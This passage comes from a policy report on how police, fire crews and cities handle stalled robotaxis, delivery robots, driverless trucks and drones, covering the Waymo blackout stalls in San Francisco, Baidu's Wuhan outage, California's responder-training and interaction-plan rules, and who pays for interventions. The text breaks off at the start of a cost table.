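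A support centre that copes easily on a normal day can fall behind within minutes. Waymo hasn't published how many requests it received or how long each took, so this example is only illustrative. Suppose that 70 remote assistants, about the number Waymo has on duty worldwide, all work on San Francisco junctions where the traffic lights are out, and that each request takes 30 seconds. They can clear 140 requests a minute, so if 200 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute.

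| Time since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 60 | 26 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 300 | 2 minutes 9 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 600 | 4 minutes 17 seconds |

Before the fifth minute is over, every new request leads to a stop of more than two minutes. Even if requests dropped after ten minutes to 100 a minute, the staff would need another 15 minutes to clear the backlog.

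In practice the queue would level off, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send a second request from another junction. If all 829 cars were waiting at once, the last would get its answer in about six minutes. The ambulance was delayed for 40 minutes, so either Waymo's staff were working far more slowly than in this example, or someone had to come and move the car. The second seems more likely, because the city described the car as disabled and had asked about a field team.

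Hiring 30 more assistants would raise capacity to 200 requests a minute, only just enough. Halving the requests would leave plenty of spare capacity without hiring anyone. It would also suit a growing company better, because a fleet five times as large might send five times as many requests in the same blackout.

Waymo has mainly chosen to reduce the number of requests from its cars. A sudden rise in questions about dark traffic signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a whole region as blacked out. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told city supervisors that cars there no longer need to ask before crossing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

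The change removes a safety check. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution when it had fewer cars, and its thousands of crossings suggest that the cars can usually do without them. But Waymo hasn't published how often an assistant told a car to stay put. If that almost never happened, the checks mostly wasted time, but if assistants regularly caught mistakes, some of the time saved will come from riskier crossings.

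The new system also handles only dark signals. After an earthquake, cars would find rubble, cracked roads and closed bridges, and one message to the fleet couldn't resolve all of those. The phone network might be down too. Philip Koopman told Axios that the blackout was "a preview of what will happen when there's an earthquake". Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal vehicle safety agency, sees a need to regulate how robotaxi operators use remote help.

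### PG&E's part

PG&E accepts responsibility for the outage. Its chief executive, Sumeet Singh, called the company's response "unacceptable" at a city hearing in February (Barnard, 2026, *SF supervisors grill PG&E officials about mass outage last December, demanding accountability*). The utility gave affected households a $200 credit and businesses about $2,500 (PG&E, 2025).

PG&E hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause of the outage. Exponent's *SF X (Mission) Substation Outage Event* (2026) concludes that an insulating board in an electrical cabinet most likely failed after touching the metal arms of a circuit breaker, with damp and dirt probably contributing. In early November, before the outage, PG&E recorded suspected water damage after removing another breaker from the same cabinet, and photographs from about that time show damage to the board. Exponent was still studying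 the root causes in May 2026.

The first fault cut off only about 14,000 customers for any length of time. Much of the later rise to 130,000 was probably deliberate, because PG&E shut down the substation and others so that firefighters could work safely. A utility that is about to switch off a district knows that the traffic signals there will go dark, so it could first warn the city and the robotaxi operators, giving them time to park cars or add staff.

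The city's emergency managers heard nothing from PG&E for two hours after the fire began, Local News Matters reported. PG&E says it notified the fire department at 2:30 p.m., although the city's records show firefighters on their way at 2:18. By either time, the fire had been burning for more than an hour. The CPUC, the state utilities commission, had found a similar delay after a 2003 fire at the same substation, when PG&E took two hours to call.

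By comparison, the Waymo outside the substation was probably a minor problem. It diverted firefighters when they were needed elsewhere, but they weren't dispatched until 74 minutes after the fire started. PG&E's crews couldn't get in to start restoring power until 6:30 p.m., long after the car had gone.

PG&E may also have contributed to Waymo's delay in suspending service. The utility's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic, and Waymo suspended service around the time this became clear, according to The Voice of San Francisco. But Waymo could see its own queue growing without PG&E's estimates, and it kept carrying passengers for almost an hour after the surge began.

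Waymo was responsible for the stalls themselves because it decided when its cars would request confirmation and how many people would answer those requests. Power cuts are also foreseeable in California, which "loses power all the time," Cummings told Axios.

PG&E has since promised to change how it notifies the city, train with city agencies and replace its paper building plans with digital ones, according to KTVU's *PG&E CEO promises change at SF hearing on December mass power outage*. Firefighters had found the paper plans hard to share and to read in the rain. Particle News, a news aggregator, reports that PG&E has also inspected all its San Francisco substations and is installing heaters and dehumidifiers. None of the reported promises includes warning robotaxi operators directly, which would cost very little.

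### The March hearing

At a state conference in January 2026, Waymo's representative refused to tell regulators how many cars had stalled during the blackout, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. The company published the number at the end of that month but reserved the right to keep similar data confidential in future. It also argued that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's rulemaking.

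San Francisco disagreed, and in February it asked the state to require every operator to write an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet, consult local agencies about it, and update it as the fleet grows. The city also asked for data on where cars had stopped and for how long, and for joint exercises to test the plans. It added that companies cooperate best while they are waiting for a permit, which is a good argument for requiring cooperation.

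San Francisco supervisors questioned Waymo on March 2, the day after one of its cars blocked the ambulance in Austin. Sam Cooper, who manages the company's incident response programme, took "full responsibility for the communication gaps". He said Waymo now keeps a communication line open during large events, KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported. Waymo also said it had given hotline staff more training, improved its staffing for major incidents and set up a way to handle the most urgent problems first. One idea raised at the hearing was to have companies such as DoorDash help with stalled cars.

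Supervisors asked Cooper why Waymo hadn't stopped the service sooner. He replied that the company hadn't immediately cancelled trips in progress because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations safely. That's a fair reason to let those trips finish, since leaving someone in a blacked-out street could be dangerous, but it doesn't explain why Waymo kept accepting new ones.

The emergency management and fire departments wanted their "avoid the area" messages to go straight into Waymo's software, but Cooper wouldn't commit to this. The request was reasonable because a Waymo had blocked Grant Avenue after two such messages. California's two-minute rule has since made the operator responsible for passing on orders, but a direct link would still be faster and would keep working when the company's staff are overwhelmed.

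The supervisors doubted the promises largely because Waymo gave few numbers. Cooper couldn't say how many extra staff Waymo had hired for surges. The company also declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked the road or when it would have more capacity. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the 30-second limit for answering calls, then due to take effect in July, with the call that had lasted almost an hour. Supervisor Myrna Melgar said Waymo's support was "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster.

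Mahmood also objected to Waymo's use of remote assistants in the Philippines. Jain said their location made no difference during the blackout. He was probably right, because the number of assistants on duty mattered far more.

The supervisors couldn't impose any of their demands, so they asked Waymo and city agencies to work with the county transportation authority on joint emergency procedures, partly funded by a federal grant. From 2028, California will also require operators to notify cities of fleetwide failures. The city would learn more from a realistic drill than from more assurances. Thirty dispatchers could call the hotline at once while Waymo simulates a surge of requests from its cars. No results from such a test seem to be public.

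### Wuhan, March 31, 2026

Baidu's Apollo Go, a Chinese robotaxi service, also had a mass failure three months after the blackout. At 8:57 p.m., police in Wuhan started receiving reports of cars blocking the roads, according to Caixin Global (2026). The police blamed a "system failure", and a traffic officer said it had affected at least 100 cars, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

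Many of the cars stopped in more dangerous places than Waymo's. Some were in the middle lanes of ring roads, with traffic passing on both sides, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step into heavy traffic, GDN Online reported. Police said nobody was hurt. Online videos showed other vehicles rear-ending stalled robotaxis, according to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026).

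One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. The car's emergency button and screen phone didn't bring effective help, and traffic police eventually got the passenger out, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). The site attributes the failure to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered an automatic stop. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Baidu still hadn't published the cause or its fixes by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

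If a lost connection was the cause, Wuhan needed a different remedy from San Francisco. More remote staff would not have helped cars that couldn't reach them. The cars would have needed to leave a fast lane and find a safer place to stop on their own. A draft Chinese national standard, completed in June 2026, would require the car's own system to handle the situation safely when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails.

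The authorities in China reacted much more strongly than those in California. Baidu suspended its service throughout Wuhan the next day, and China stopped authorising robotaxis for several months, until July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026). Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in August, but only in outlying districts. In California, Waymo was carrying passengers again the day after the blackout.

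Police facing a similar failure should probably go first to cars in fast lanes, starting with any that still have people inside. Officers can protect those cars from approaching traffic before anyone gets through to the company. A car stopped at a city junction may cause a longer traffic jam, but its passengers can usually walk away.

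## Delivery robots, driverless trucks and drones

Responders dealing with a delivery robot, a driverless truck or a drone have the same tasks as with a robotaxi. They have to identify and contact the owner, keep the machine still and get it out of the way. How they do this depends largely on the machine's weight. Two firefighters can probably carry a small sidewalk robot, but they can't push a loaded truck off a freeway or reach a drone in the air.

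### Delivery robots at police and fire scenes

On June 15, 2026, police in Chandler, Arizona, were dealing with a possible weapons incident when DoorDash's food delivery robot, Dot, approached their perimeter. Officers told it to turn around, but it kept coming, according to *Food Delivery Robot Caught in the Middle of Arizona SWAT Situation*. Police had to call DoorDash, which sent a technician to take the robot away in a box truck, Geo News (2026) reported.

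DoorDash said that Dot had "stopped and waited safely". This is compatible with the police account if the robot did not respond to the officers at first and stopped later. But the police wanted it gone, and moving a stationary robot meant bringing a civilian technician to an armed incident.

Firefighters at a fire in Jersey City, New Jersey, were lowering a 35-foot ladder when an Avride delivery robot drove under their chest-high caution tape. They stopped work while the robot made repeated three-point turns, trying to get through. Eventually they moved the ladder and a hose, and the robot drove on. Battalion Chief Richard Gorman describes the incident in 1st Responder News' *Automated Delivery Robot disrupts Jersey City Fireground Activity*. Avride's local manager told the department that the robot would have recognised a traffic cone. If that's right, crews can keep these robots out by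 placing a few cones below the tape.

Gorman also warns that a robot's low sensors may not detect a fire engine until it is in the crosswalk. In January 2026, a Los Angeles ambulance carrying a patient collided with a robot from Coco, another delivery company, at a Hollywood junction. Nobody was hurt, but the fire department had to send a second ambulance to finish the journey, according to CBS News' *Ambulance collides with food delivery robot in Hollywood, no injuries reported*.

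### Whether a crew may lift one away

At an emergency, police and firefighters can probably move a robot under their ordinary powers to clear an obstruction. The permit rules and company material described below don't seem to forbid it. Gorman's checklist for fire crews includes gesturing at the robot to stop, immobilising it if necessary, checking for battery hazards and moving it out of the way. He says remote staff are slow to take over because they first try to work out how the robot got into trouble.

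Bystanders have less protection than emergency crews. In October 2026, Philadelphia police arrested Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, for blocking a delivery robot (Sottile, 2026, *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*). She had made a habit of standing in front of delivery robots, so her case is very different from that of a firefighter who moves one to clear a path for a stretcher.

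Whether a crew can move a robot by hand depends mainly on its weight. Los Angeles caps sidewalk robots at 100 pounds and Boston at 150 including cargo, so two or three people can usually lift one. Dot weighs 350 pounds and can reach 20 mph (Klebanov, 2025, *Meet Dot*), and lifting it by hand could easily injure a firefighter. If there's time, a crew should also phone the company before lifting any robot, since the wheels could start turning. Serve Robotics, which runs sidewalk robots in several cities, has round-the-clock centres that can pause, reroute or disable them (Diaz, *Introducing Our First Responder Interaction Plan (FRIP)*).

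Sometimes the robot should stay where it is, such as after a crash that injures someone. The New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center reports that after a collision in Jersey City that injured a cyclist, an Avride robot appeared to be leaving the scene when a bystander stopped it. Police investigating a crash should have the company hold the robot and keep its video.

### A robot on the railway

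On the evening of January 15, 2026, a Coco delivery robot stopped on a railway crossing in Miami and sat there for about 15 minutes before a Brightline passenger train destroyed it. A witness said an Uber Eats driver had contacted Coco to report the robot's location (Fox Business, *Video captures train smashing into food delivery robot*). Coco blamed a rare hardware failure (NDTV, *Food Delivery Robot Stuck On Tracks Demolished By Train In Miami*). *Delivery robot hit by Brightline train after getting stuck on tracks* (Knese, 2026) describes a similar collision in Fort Lauderdale that Friday, probably the same incident, misreported.

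The driver was sensible to call Coco, but Coco couldn't stop a train. American railway crossings have a blue sign with the railroad's emergency number and an identification number for the crossing. Fifteen minutes should have been enough for a warning to reach the train. Anyone who finds a machine on the tracks should call the number on the sign first, then 911, then the machine's owner. Nobody should walk onto the tracks to rescue a robot until the railroad confirms it has stopped train traffic.

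Nobody was reported hurt in Miami because the robot was so small. Congressman Jimmy Patronis of Florida made this point in a letter asking the National Transportation Safety Board whether it was studying autonomous vehicles at crossings (Patronis, 2026). A loaded truck on the same tracks could derail a train.

### What city permits require

Los Angeles has some of the more detailed rules, which its transportation department (LADOT) set out in *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules and Guidelines* (2021). Each robot must show a unique identifier, a toll-free number and an email address. Its operator must have a staffed centre in the city and a contact available 24 hours a day for emergency removals. When the city reports a robot that has broken down or parked badly, the company has two hours to deal with it.

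A two-hour wait is reasonable when a robot blocks a wheelchair ramp overnight, but it is too long for someone in a wheelchair who needs the ramp now, or at a fire. California's requirement to answer calls within 30 seconds probably doesn't help, because it applies only to companies with autonomous vehicle permits from the state DMV.

Los Angeles can also order a company to deactivate and remove every robot in an area during an emergency. The robots stay out until the city allows them back, so the order doesn't need to be extended. But only the transportation department can issue the order, and the rules set no deadline for carrying it out, so a fire captain who needs a robot moved at night would do better to call the robot's contact number.

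Insurance requirements for delivery robots vary a lot. Los Angeles requires at least $1 million in general liability cover, another $1 million in umbrella cover and a bond of $100 per robot. Arlington, Virginia, requires only $100,000 in liability cover, according to Arlington County's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDDs) in Arlington*. Boston asks for insurance without naming a sum, and expects companies to be able to lock down and remove their robots when told to, according to the City of Boston's *Sidewalk delivery robots*.

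Los Angeles is reviewing its rules on delivery robots, and nearby Glendale and Long Beach were still drafting theirs in 2026, LAist's *Delivery bots* reported. Florida cities can't ban the robots or limit their number. Coral Gables has instead set a 7 mph speed limit and a 30-minute limit on loitering, according to Miami Herald's *Changes are coming for the food delivery robots in Coral Gables*.

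### Stopping and inspecting a driverless truck

A loaded tractor-trailer can weigh 80,000 pounds, about 16 times as much as a large electric car. Kodiak's *First Responder Interaction Plan* tells responders never to push one of the company's driverless trucks with any vehicle. Most officers couldn't realistically drive the truck instead, because they lack the licence and practice to handle a heavy truck with air brakes. Kodiak keeps a cab key in a lockbox on the truck and gives out the combination by phone, but only so that responders can switch the truck off.

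A traffic stop works roughly like this.

1. Follow the truck with lights and siren on. It should move to the right shoulder and stop.
2. Check that it has finished driving. A Kodiak flashes its hazard lights and the amber beacons on its sensor pods. A truck from Bot Auto, a Texas company, turns off a blue light below its mirrors, according to Bot Auto's *First Responder Interaction Plan*.
3. Approach on the passenger side, away from traffic, and phone the company. Kodiak puts its number and a QR code on both cab windows.
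4. Ask the staff to confirm that the truck can't move. A Kodiak also has an outside switch, labelled "Clear to Launch", that holds a stopped truck when set to OFF. On a Bot Auto, get into the cab with dispatch's help, pull out the red and yellow parking brake buttons and select neutral.
5. Take the registration and insurance papers from the holder on the passenger side, behind the cab doors. Kodiak's staff can also report the truck's mechanical condition and who last inspected it, and when.
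6. Tell the company when you have finished, and stand clear before it releases the truck.

Few robotaxis have an off switch like Kodiak's, which works without a phone call. After someone uses it, the driving system can't restart without permission from Kodiak's command centre. But the switch is on the driver's side, so if the truck is stopped on the right shoulder, an officer has to stand next to passing traffic to reach it. It therefore makes sense to phone first and use the switch if nobody answers.

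Once an officer has finished a traffic stop, Kodiak's staff can send the truck on its way. But a Bot Auto truck that has put itself into its safe stopped state won't restart its journey, so a company crew may have to collect it even after a routine stop.

If a truck breaks down, Kodiak sends a response team and calls a heavy-duty tow truck, which could take a long time on a remote highway. There seem to be no well-documented cases of a driverless truck blocking a fire crew, so these procedures have been tested far less than those for robotaxis. Responders should also check that a plan covers trucks with nobody inside, because one that Waabi has on file in Texas explicitly excludes driverless operation.

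### Warning other traffic

A driver whose truck breaks down on an American highway must put out warning triangles or flares within ten minutes. On a divided highway, the farthest one goes about 200 feet behind the truck. A driverless truck has nobody to do this, so Kodiak uses flashing beacons instead, under an exemption from the federal truck safety agency.

The beacons start immediately, and nobody has to walk along the freeway. But they are on the truck, so a driver coming round a bend or over a hill may not see them until it's too late to stop. The first officer to arrive should put flares or cones well back from the truck, as for any other breakdown.

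### California's exemption for heavy trucks

California exempts commercial trucks of 10,001 pounds or more from the voice link and override duties, and from the clause that ties permit renewals and expansions to certified compliance. Truck operators must still have the phone line, but the law doesn't give the DMV that means of enforcing the requirement. Heavy passenger vehicles get none of these exemptions.

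Two plausible reasons for treating trucks differently are that police already have separate procedures for inspecting them and that a firefighter who tried to drive one could do a great deal of damage. Neither justifies leaving out a voice link, which only lets an officer talk to the company. The link would be most useful on a rural highway, where the officer's own phone may have no signal, if the truck has a better connection.

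The DMV's other rules reduce the risk somewhat. According to the California State Assembly paper, driverless trucks can't carry hazardous materials, bulk liquids or oversized loads, and they mostly have to stay off roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, though a responder may direct them onto one. A company must test for 500,000 miles with a driver before it can test without one. The state therefore has some time to write better rules for responders before driverless trucks become common there.

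### Drones with a pilot

Most drones that interfere with emergency crews have a pilot, usually a hobbyist who wants to see the fire. The quickest lawful way to remove the drone is to find its pilot. Most drones must broadcast an identification number, their position and the location of the controller or take-off point. Police nearby can pick up the signal and ask the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) who registered the drone.

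Fire crews may not shoot a drone down, knock it down with a hose or jam its signal. US law treats a drone as an aircraft, and destroying an aircraft is a federal crime. For years only the departments of Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security had clear authority to disable one. In December 2025 Congress extended this power to state and local police and prison agencies if their officers have federal training and use approved equipment. It didn't extend the power to fire departments or utilities.

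During the Palisades fire in Los Angeles in January 2025, a drone hit a firefighting plane and made a hole in its wing. The plane landed safely but was out of service for several days. The drone's pilot had flown it more than a mile towards the fire and lost sight of the drone. He later pleaded guilty and agreed to pay for repairs.

When a drone enters the airspace over a wildfire, the fire's air supervisors usually order aircraft to move away or land until it has gone. A $1,000 drone can stop water drops over a whole section of the fire without hitting anything. Crews on the ground should report the drone's position and direction to the incident commander and keep working while police look for the pilot.

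### Autonomous drones and power lines

Delivery drones fly planned routes largely by themselves, with a remote supervisor who may be watching several at once. No pilot is nearby, so responders have to call the company. In October 2025, two Amazon drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, one after the other. A responder who finds one crashed drone should ask the company to stop other flights on that route.

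The following month an Amazon drone in Waco, Texas, cut an overhead internet cable while climbing away from a delivery. Hitting a power line is much more dangerous. In 2022 a drone from Wing, Alphabet's delivery company, came down on an 11,000-volt line near Brisbane, Australia, and caught fire. About 2,000 customers lost power.

If a drone is hanging from a power line, responders should treat the line, the drone and anything touching either as live. They should keep everyone well back, including the drone's operator, and call the electricity company, even if the drone looks easy to knock down with a pole. The company's crew will normally cut the power and ground the line before removing the drone, or use insulated tools if they need to keep the power on.

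| Machine | Contact route | Local stop control | Usual way of moving it | Who attends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small sidewalk robot | Number on the robot | Often none for responders; block its path | Remote staff drive it away, or a crew lifts it | Company worker, if needed |
| DoorDash Dot | Call to DoorDash | Officers' commands failed in Chandler | Box truck | DoorDash technician |
| Driverless truck | Number or QR code on the cab, or the company's emergency line | Outside switch on a Kodiak; parking brake inside a Bot Auto | Company restarts it, where possible, or heavy-duty tow | Company response team and tow crew |
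| Piloted drone | Pilot, traced through the drone's broadcast | None for fire crews; trained and authorised police may disable it | Pilot lands it | Police |
| Autonomous delivery drone | Operator's support centre | None for fire crews in flight | Operator recalls it or collects it | Company staff, plus the utility if it hits a line |

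## Training police and fire crews

A police officer in a California city may soon have to handle two models of Waymo, a Zoox, a driverless truck and several makes of delivery robot, each with its own procedure. Most officers and firefighters won't get much practice. San Francisco's fire department had about 50 reports of driverless-car incidents in 2023 by early August, a rate of about two a year for each of its roughly 45 stations. Crews work in shifts, so an individual firefighter might have handled one every year or two. The fleets have grown a lot since then, but a stuck robotaxi is probably still an unusual call for most crews.

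People forget procedures they rarely use. CPR skills fade within months without practice, and most officers will take control of a robotaxi less often than they do CPR. It therefore makes sense to memorise only which companies run vehicles locally, how to reach them, how to keep a vehicle from driving off, and which parts may carry high voltage. The rest can go on a card in the cab.

### What each job needs to know

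| Job | What to know before the first incident | Who has to teach it in California |
|---|---|---|
| Police officer | How to hold a car still, ask for its release and drive it; how to report a traffic violation | Operators; from 2028, also a voluntary state course |
| Firefighter | How to hold and move a car, cut its power, free passengers and fight a battery fire | Operators |
| Paramedic | How to reach the company and get passengers out | Operators, under the DMV's testing rules; the state law on override training leaves paramedics out |
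| Dispatcher | Each company's number, and how to order a fleet out of an area | The training rules don't mention dispatchers |
| Traffic or utility worker | Whom to ask for help | The training rules don't mention them either |

It is odd that the training leaves out dispatchers, because they made 31 calls to Waymo during the San Francisco blackout. A department can train them itself with a short briefing and a list of phone numbers.

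Operators do much of the training. Waymo offers in-person sessions through a team with first-responder experience. It also publishes a video and a guide to each model, which a small department can use while it waits for a session. Reading is probably enough to learn a phone number or what a light means, but officers learn to take the car out of self-driving mode better by sitting in it, because they can feel whether the gear control responds.

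The California DMV's rules for driverless testing require operators to regularly train first responders in their area. The training must cover collisions, traffic stops and cars stuck in a live traffic lane. Operators must also send the DMV a course outline, the dates of past sessions and the agencies that took part. State law separately requires training for police and firefighters on any override system.

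### What an interaction plan must contain

According to the California State Assembly paper, California has required operators to write a first responder interaction plan since 2018, but the April 2026 rules require much more detail. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same requirements to commercial services. The rules list the plan's contents under 15 headings, which can be grouped by what the crew is trying to do.

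| What the crew is trying to do | What the plan must explain |
|---|---|
| Identify the vehicle | What it looks like, and the area, roads, speeds, weather and hours it is designed for |
| Reach the company | The emergency number, the voice link, the company's address, and what its remote staff do and when |
| Make the vehicle safe to approach | How to approach it, tell whether it is driving itself, switch that off and confirm that it is off; how to immobilise it with any override system |
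| Get people out | How to tell whether anyone is inside, how to help them out, and where crews may or may not cut |
| Deal with fire and electricity | The power source, how to disconnect it, and any unusual fire hazards |
| Clear the road | How to drive or otherwise remove the vehicle, and how to tow it safely |
| Check the papers | Where to find the registration, permit and proof of insurance |

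The last heading covers any other hazard the operator thinks responders should know about. Plans for heavy trucks must also explain how the truck will behave at an inspection. The operator has to certify that its remote staff won't move a truck during a stop or inspection unless an officer tells them to.

The item on confirming that self-driving mode is off may be the most useful, since a crew that gets this wrong could be standing in front of a car that is about to move. The item on clearing the road is weaker. It calls for instructions that let responders act "independently or in concert with" remote staff, so a company can presumably comply by telling crews to phone its staff, even if nobody can move its cars without the company's help.

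### How often the plan changes

Operators must review the plan at least once a year and update it as needed after incidents involving responders. The California DMV announcement calls the reviews "annual updates", which slightly overstates the duty because a review may find nothing to change. Each review must still lead to a new version of the operator's training programme.

If the way responders deal with a vehicle changes materially, the operator must send a revised plan to the DMV and the Highway Patrol before it runs vehicles with the change. That clause doesn't cover local fire or police departments, so each department should have someone check the operators' websites every few months.

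At least 10 business days before driverless testing begins, the operator must tell local agencies where to find the plan online. That is enough time to print cards and give dispatchers the phone number, but not to put a whole department through a class.

### One crew, several plans

For now, California crews have fewer plans to deal with than the 18 on file in Texas, but even two or three can confuse people. The rules specify the subjects each plan must cover but don't set a common layout or sequence of steps.

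Different companies' procedures are similar enough that officers can mix them up. An officer trained on a Waymo Jaguar might misread a Tesla's hazard lights, or waste time asking Zoox for permission to drive its vehicle, which has no steering wheel.

A department can reduce the confusion by rewriting the plans as one card per vehicle, each listing the same items in the same order: the phone number, how to hold the vehicle still, how to confirm that it won't move, who can move it, and what never to cut. One person could probably keep a handful of these cards up to date for a whole region, which seems a much better use of time than asking thousands of people to read several long guides.

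### How many people Waymo has trained

By June 2026, Waymo had trained more than 35,000 responders in person at more than 150 agencies, up from 8,500 in an earlier count. It had trained about 1,000 of them in San Francisco by March 2026.

The national figure works out at roughly 230 people per agency. That would cover all of a small department but only a small fraction of the Los Angeles police, who have more than 8,000 officers. San Francisco's police and fire departments together have more than 3,000 uniformed staff, so Waymo had reached at most about a third of them. The share ready to deal with a Waymo is probably lower, because the total is cumulative and presumably includes people who have since retired or changed jobs, and some who trained before the Ojai arrived.

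Training a third of responders may still be useful if the trained people are well spread out. If one in three firefighters has taken the course and they are scattered at random, a crew of four has about an 80% chance of including at least one of them. The chance is about 56% for two officers in a patrol car and 33% for an officer working alone. But a session at a fire station trains a whole crew together, which leaves other crews with no one trained. A department with limited time should train one or two people from every crew first, and give priority to officers who patrol alone.

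### Whether training works

These figures count the people who attended but don't measure what they learned or how much they remembered six months later. California's reporting rules have the same weakness, because they require an outline, dates and agencies but no test results.

The street cases offer a little evidence that training helps. The officer in Austin went straight to the QR code and moved the car faster than the deputy in Dallas, who first tried talking to the car. Knowing the procedure probably helped the Austin officer, but it isn't clear whether either man had taken Waymo's course, and Waymo caused part of the Dallas delay.

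A department could learn more from a drill in which it parks a borrowed robotaxi across a closed street and sends in crews who don't know what they will find. Some crews would have trained in the past month, some a year or more ago, and some never, and half of each group would carry a card. The department would time each crew from its arrival until the car moved, and note any dangerous mistakes, such as standing in front of a car still in self-driving mode. If untrained crews with a card did nearly as well as recently trained ones, most people could skip the class.

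The DMV may also be able to compare agencies, since it receives the training dates and reports of how long each immobilised car waited for a driver. It would have to work out which agency attended each incident. It would also have to separate the effect of training from that of experience with robotaxis, because the agencies with the most training probably also encounter the most robotaxis.

### The dispute over training as a remedy

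Waymo presents its training as part of introducing its cars safely, and there is a good case for this. Even if robotaxis stop blocking ambulances, they will still crash and catch fire, and crews need to know where they can cut into a car to free a passenger. Training also saves time when an officer is already beside a stuck car.

At the March 2026 hearing, Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, and other city leaders complained that responders had become "default roadside assistance", KQED reported. Patrick Rabbitt, the fire department's deputy chief of operations, said firefighters have to move a stalled Waymo themselves when they can't reach the company or its remote staff can't move the car.

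Training doesn't solve either of Rabbitt's problems. The dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold during the blackout already knew which number to call, and more training would not have shortened the wait.

Training police and fire crews could also give operators a reason to employ fewer staff of their own. If a police officer can clear a Waymo in 90 seconds, the company saves the cost of sending somebody. The training is still worthwhile because it also helps patients in blocked ambulances, but regulators shouldn't accept a large number of trained responders as evidence that an operator has enough staff.

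Senator Cortese made a similar argument for his bill, SB 1246. Responders "cannot afford to wait on understaffed remote operators", he said in a statement printed in the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026). The governor signed the bill on September 30, 2026. It covers training but also requires operators to send their own technicians to the scene, which suggests legislators didn't think training was enough.

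### The police-training commission's new role

California's Commission on Peace Officer Standards and Training (POST) sets training standards for the state's police. Starting July 1, 2028, SB 1246 requires POST to write uniform guidelines for the override training and written guidance that operators provide. POST must also set up a process to review and certify that material, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026).

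POST will also create an optional course for police officers. It must cover the state's rules for driverless commercial vehicles in an emergency, standard ways to use override systems and interact with the vehicles, and how to issue a notice of noncompliance, which reports a vehicle's traffic violation. The law encourages departments to add regular refreshers and suggests inviting the companies to help teach.

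Common guidelines should help with the problem of several plans, as long as POST requires one layout and one set of terms. But the law doesn't expressly bar an operator from using uncertified material, and its civil penalties are for other failures. It also sets no deadline for POST to finish the course or certify the first guide. If Waymo meets its target of 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, most of that growth will come before the new system starts.

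An earlier version of the bill would have had the Highway Patrol write the guidelines with the State Fire Marshal and approve the override systems, according to a California Legislature analysis. Under the final law, POST can refuse to certify a guide that is confusing, but it cannot reject an override system for the same reason. Giving the task to POST instead may also tilt the guidelines towards police work. The law requires POST to consult the fire marshal's office and dispatch agencies about the police course, but it creates no equivalent course for firefighters, paramedics or dispatchers.

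### Who pays for the time in class

POST may charge operators enough to cover the reasonable cost of writing the guidelines and certifying their material. The fee provision doesn't cover the police course, so the state will probably pay for that. The certification fees may not meet the full cost of certification either. Staff who reviewed an earlier version thought fees were unlikely to cover all of the Highway Patrol's personnel costs, according to another California Legislature analysis.

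The larger cost is likely to be the responders' time. Operators have to provide training, but neither the DMV's training rules nor SB 1246 requires them to pay attendees' wages, so police and fire departments presumably do. If a session lasts an hour and each person's time costs $100 an hour, including benefits, training 1,000 people would cost $100,000 in staff time. Annual sessions for each of three operators would cost $300,000 a year, plus any overtime for the people who cover the attendees' shifts.

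A city could cut training costs by combining the operators' sessions into one and putting the details on cards. It could also ask operators to pay for the hours crews spend in training, in the same agreement that covers damage to the operators' cars. This seems reasonable because the operators' vehicles create the need for training, and the city would have a stronger case if it used a drill to show how many hours its crews need.

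## What an intervention costs and who pays by default

When a police officer moves a stuck robotaxi, the city pays for the officer's time and usually can't bill the company unless a statute allows it. That time costs little, but the delay can cost far more, and most of that loss falls on people who have no practical way to claim for it.

### The parts of the cost

This is roughly the starting position in most US states, before a contract, permit or special law changes it.

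| Cost | Who bears it by default |
|---|---|
| Crew and dispatcher time, fuel and equipment | The public agency, and so its taxpayers |
| Towing | Usually the operator, as the vehicle's owner |
| Damage to public property, such as a fire hose | The agency at first, though it can sue an operator that was at fault |
| Damage to the robotaxi | The operator, unless it can show that a responder was legally at fault |
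| Training | The operator pays the instructors, and agencies pay the wages of the people they send |
| Traffic delay | Drivers and passengers, who generally can't sue over lost time alone |
| Transit delay | Passengers, and the transit agency if it has to pay overtime |
| A responder's injury | The employer, through workers' compensation, which it can sometimes recover |
| Harm to a patient | The patient, their family and their health insurer, unless they can prove a claim |

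### Two worked examples

In May 2026 the California Highway Patrol estimated that 61 new full-time posts would cost about $17 million a year, according to GovBuddy's copy of a Senate committee analysis. That is about $279,000 a post, or $134 an hour for a working year of 2,080 paid hours. The hourly figure is a rough guide, because the posts were mostly for certifying technicians and reviewing equipment, and the total may include more than pay. In *People v. Minor* (2002), a California case about the cost of enforcing local codes, an officer's time was priced at $52 an hour in the claim. The examples use $134 for everybody, which is probably too high for a paramedic.

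In the first example, a robotaxi blocks an ambulance for three minutes. Two paramedics wait while a police officer moves the car. In the second, one officer spends 30 minutes getting into a car and driving it somewhere safe.

| | Three-minute block | 30-minute relocation |
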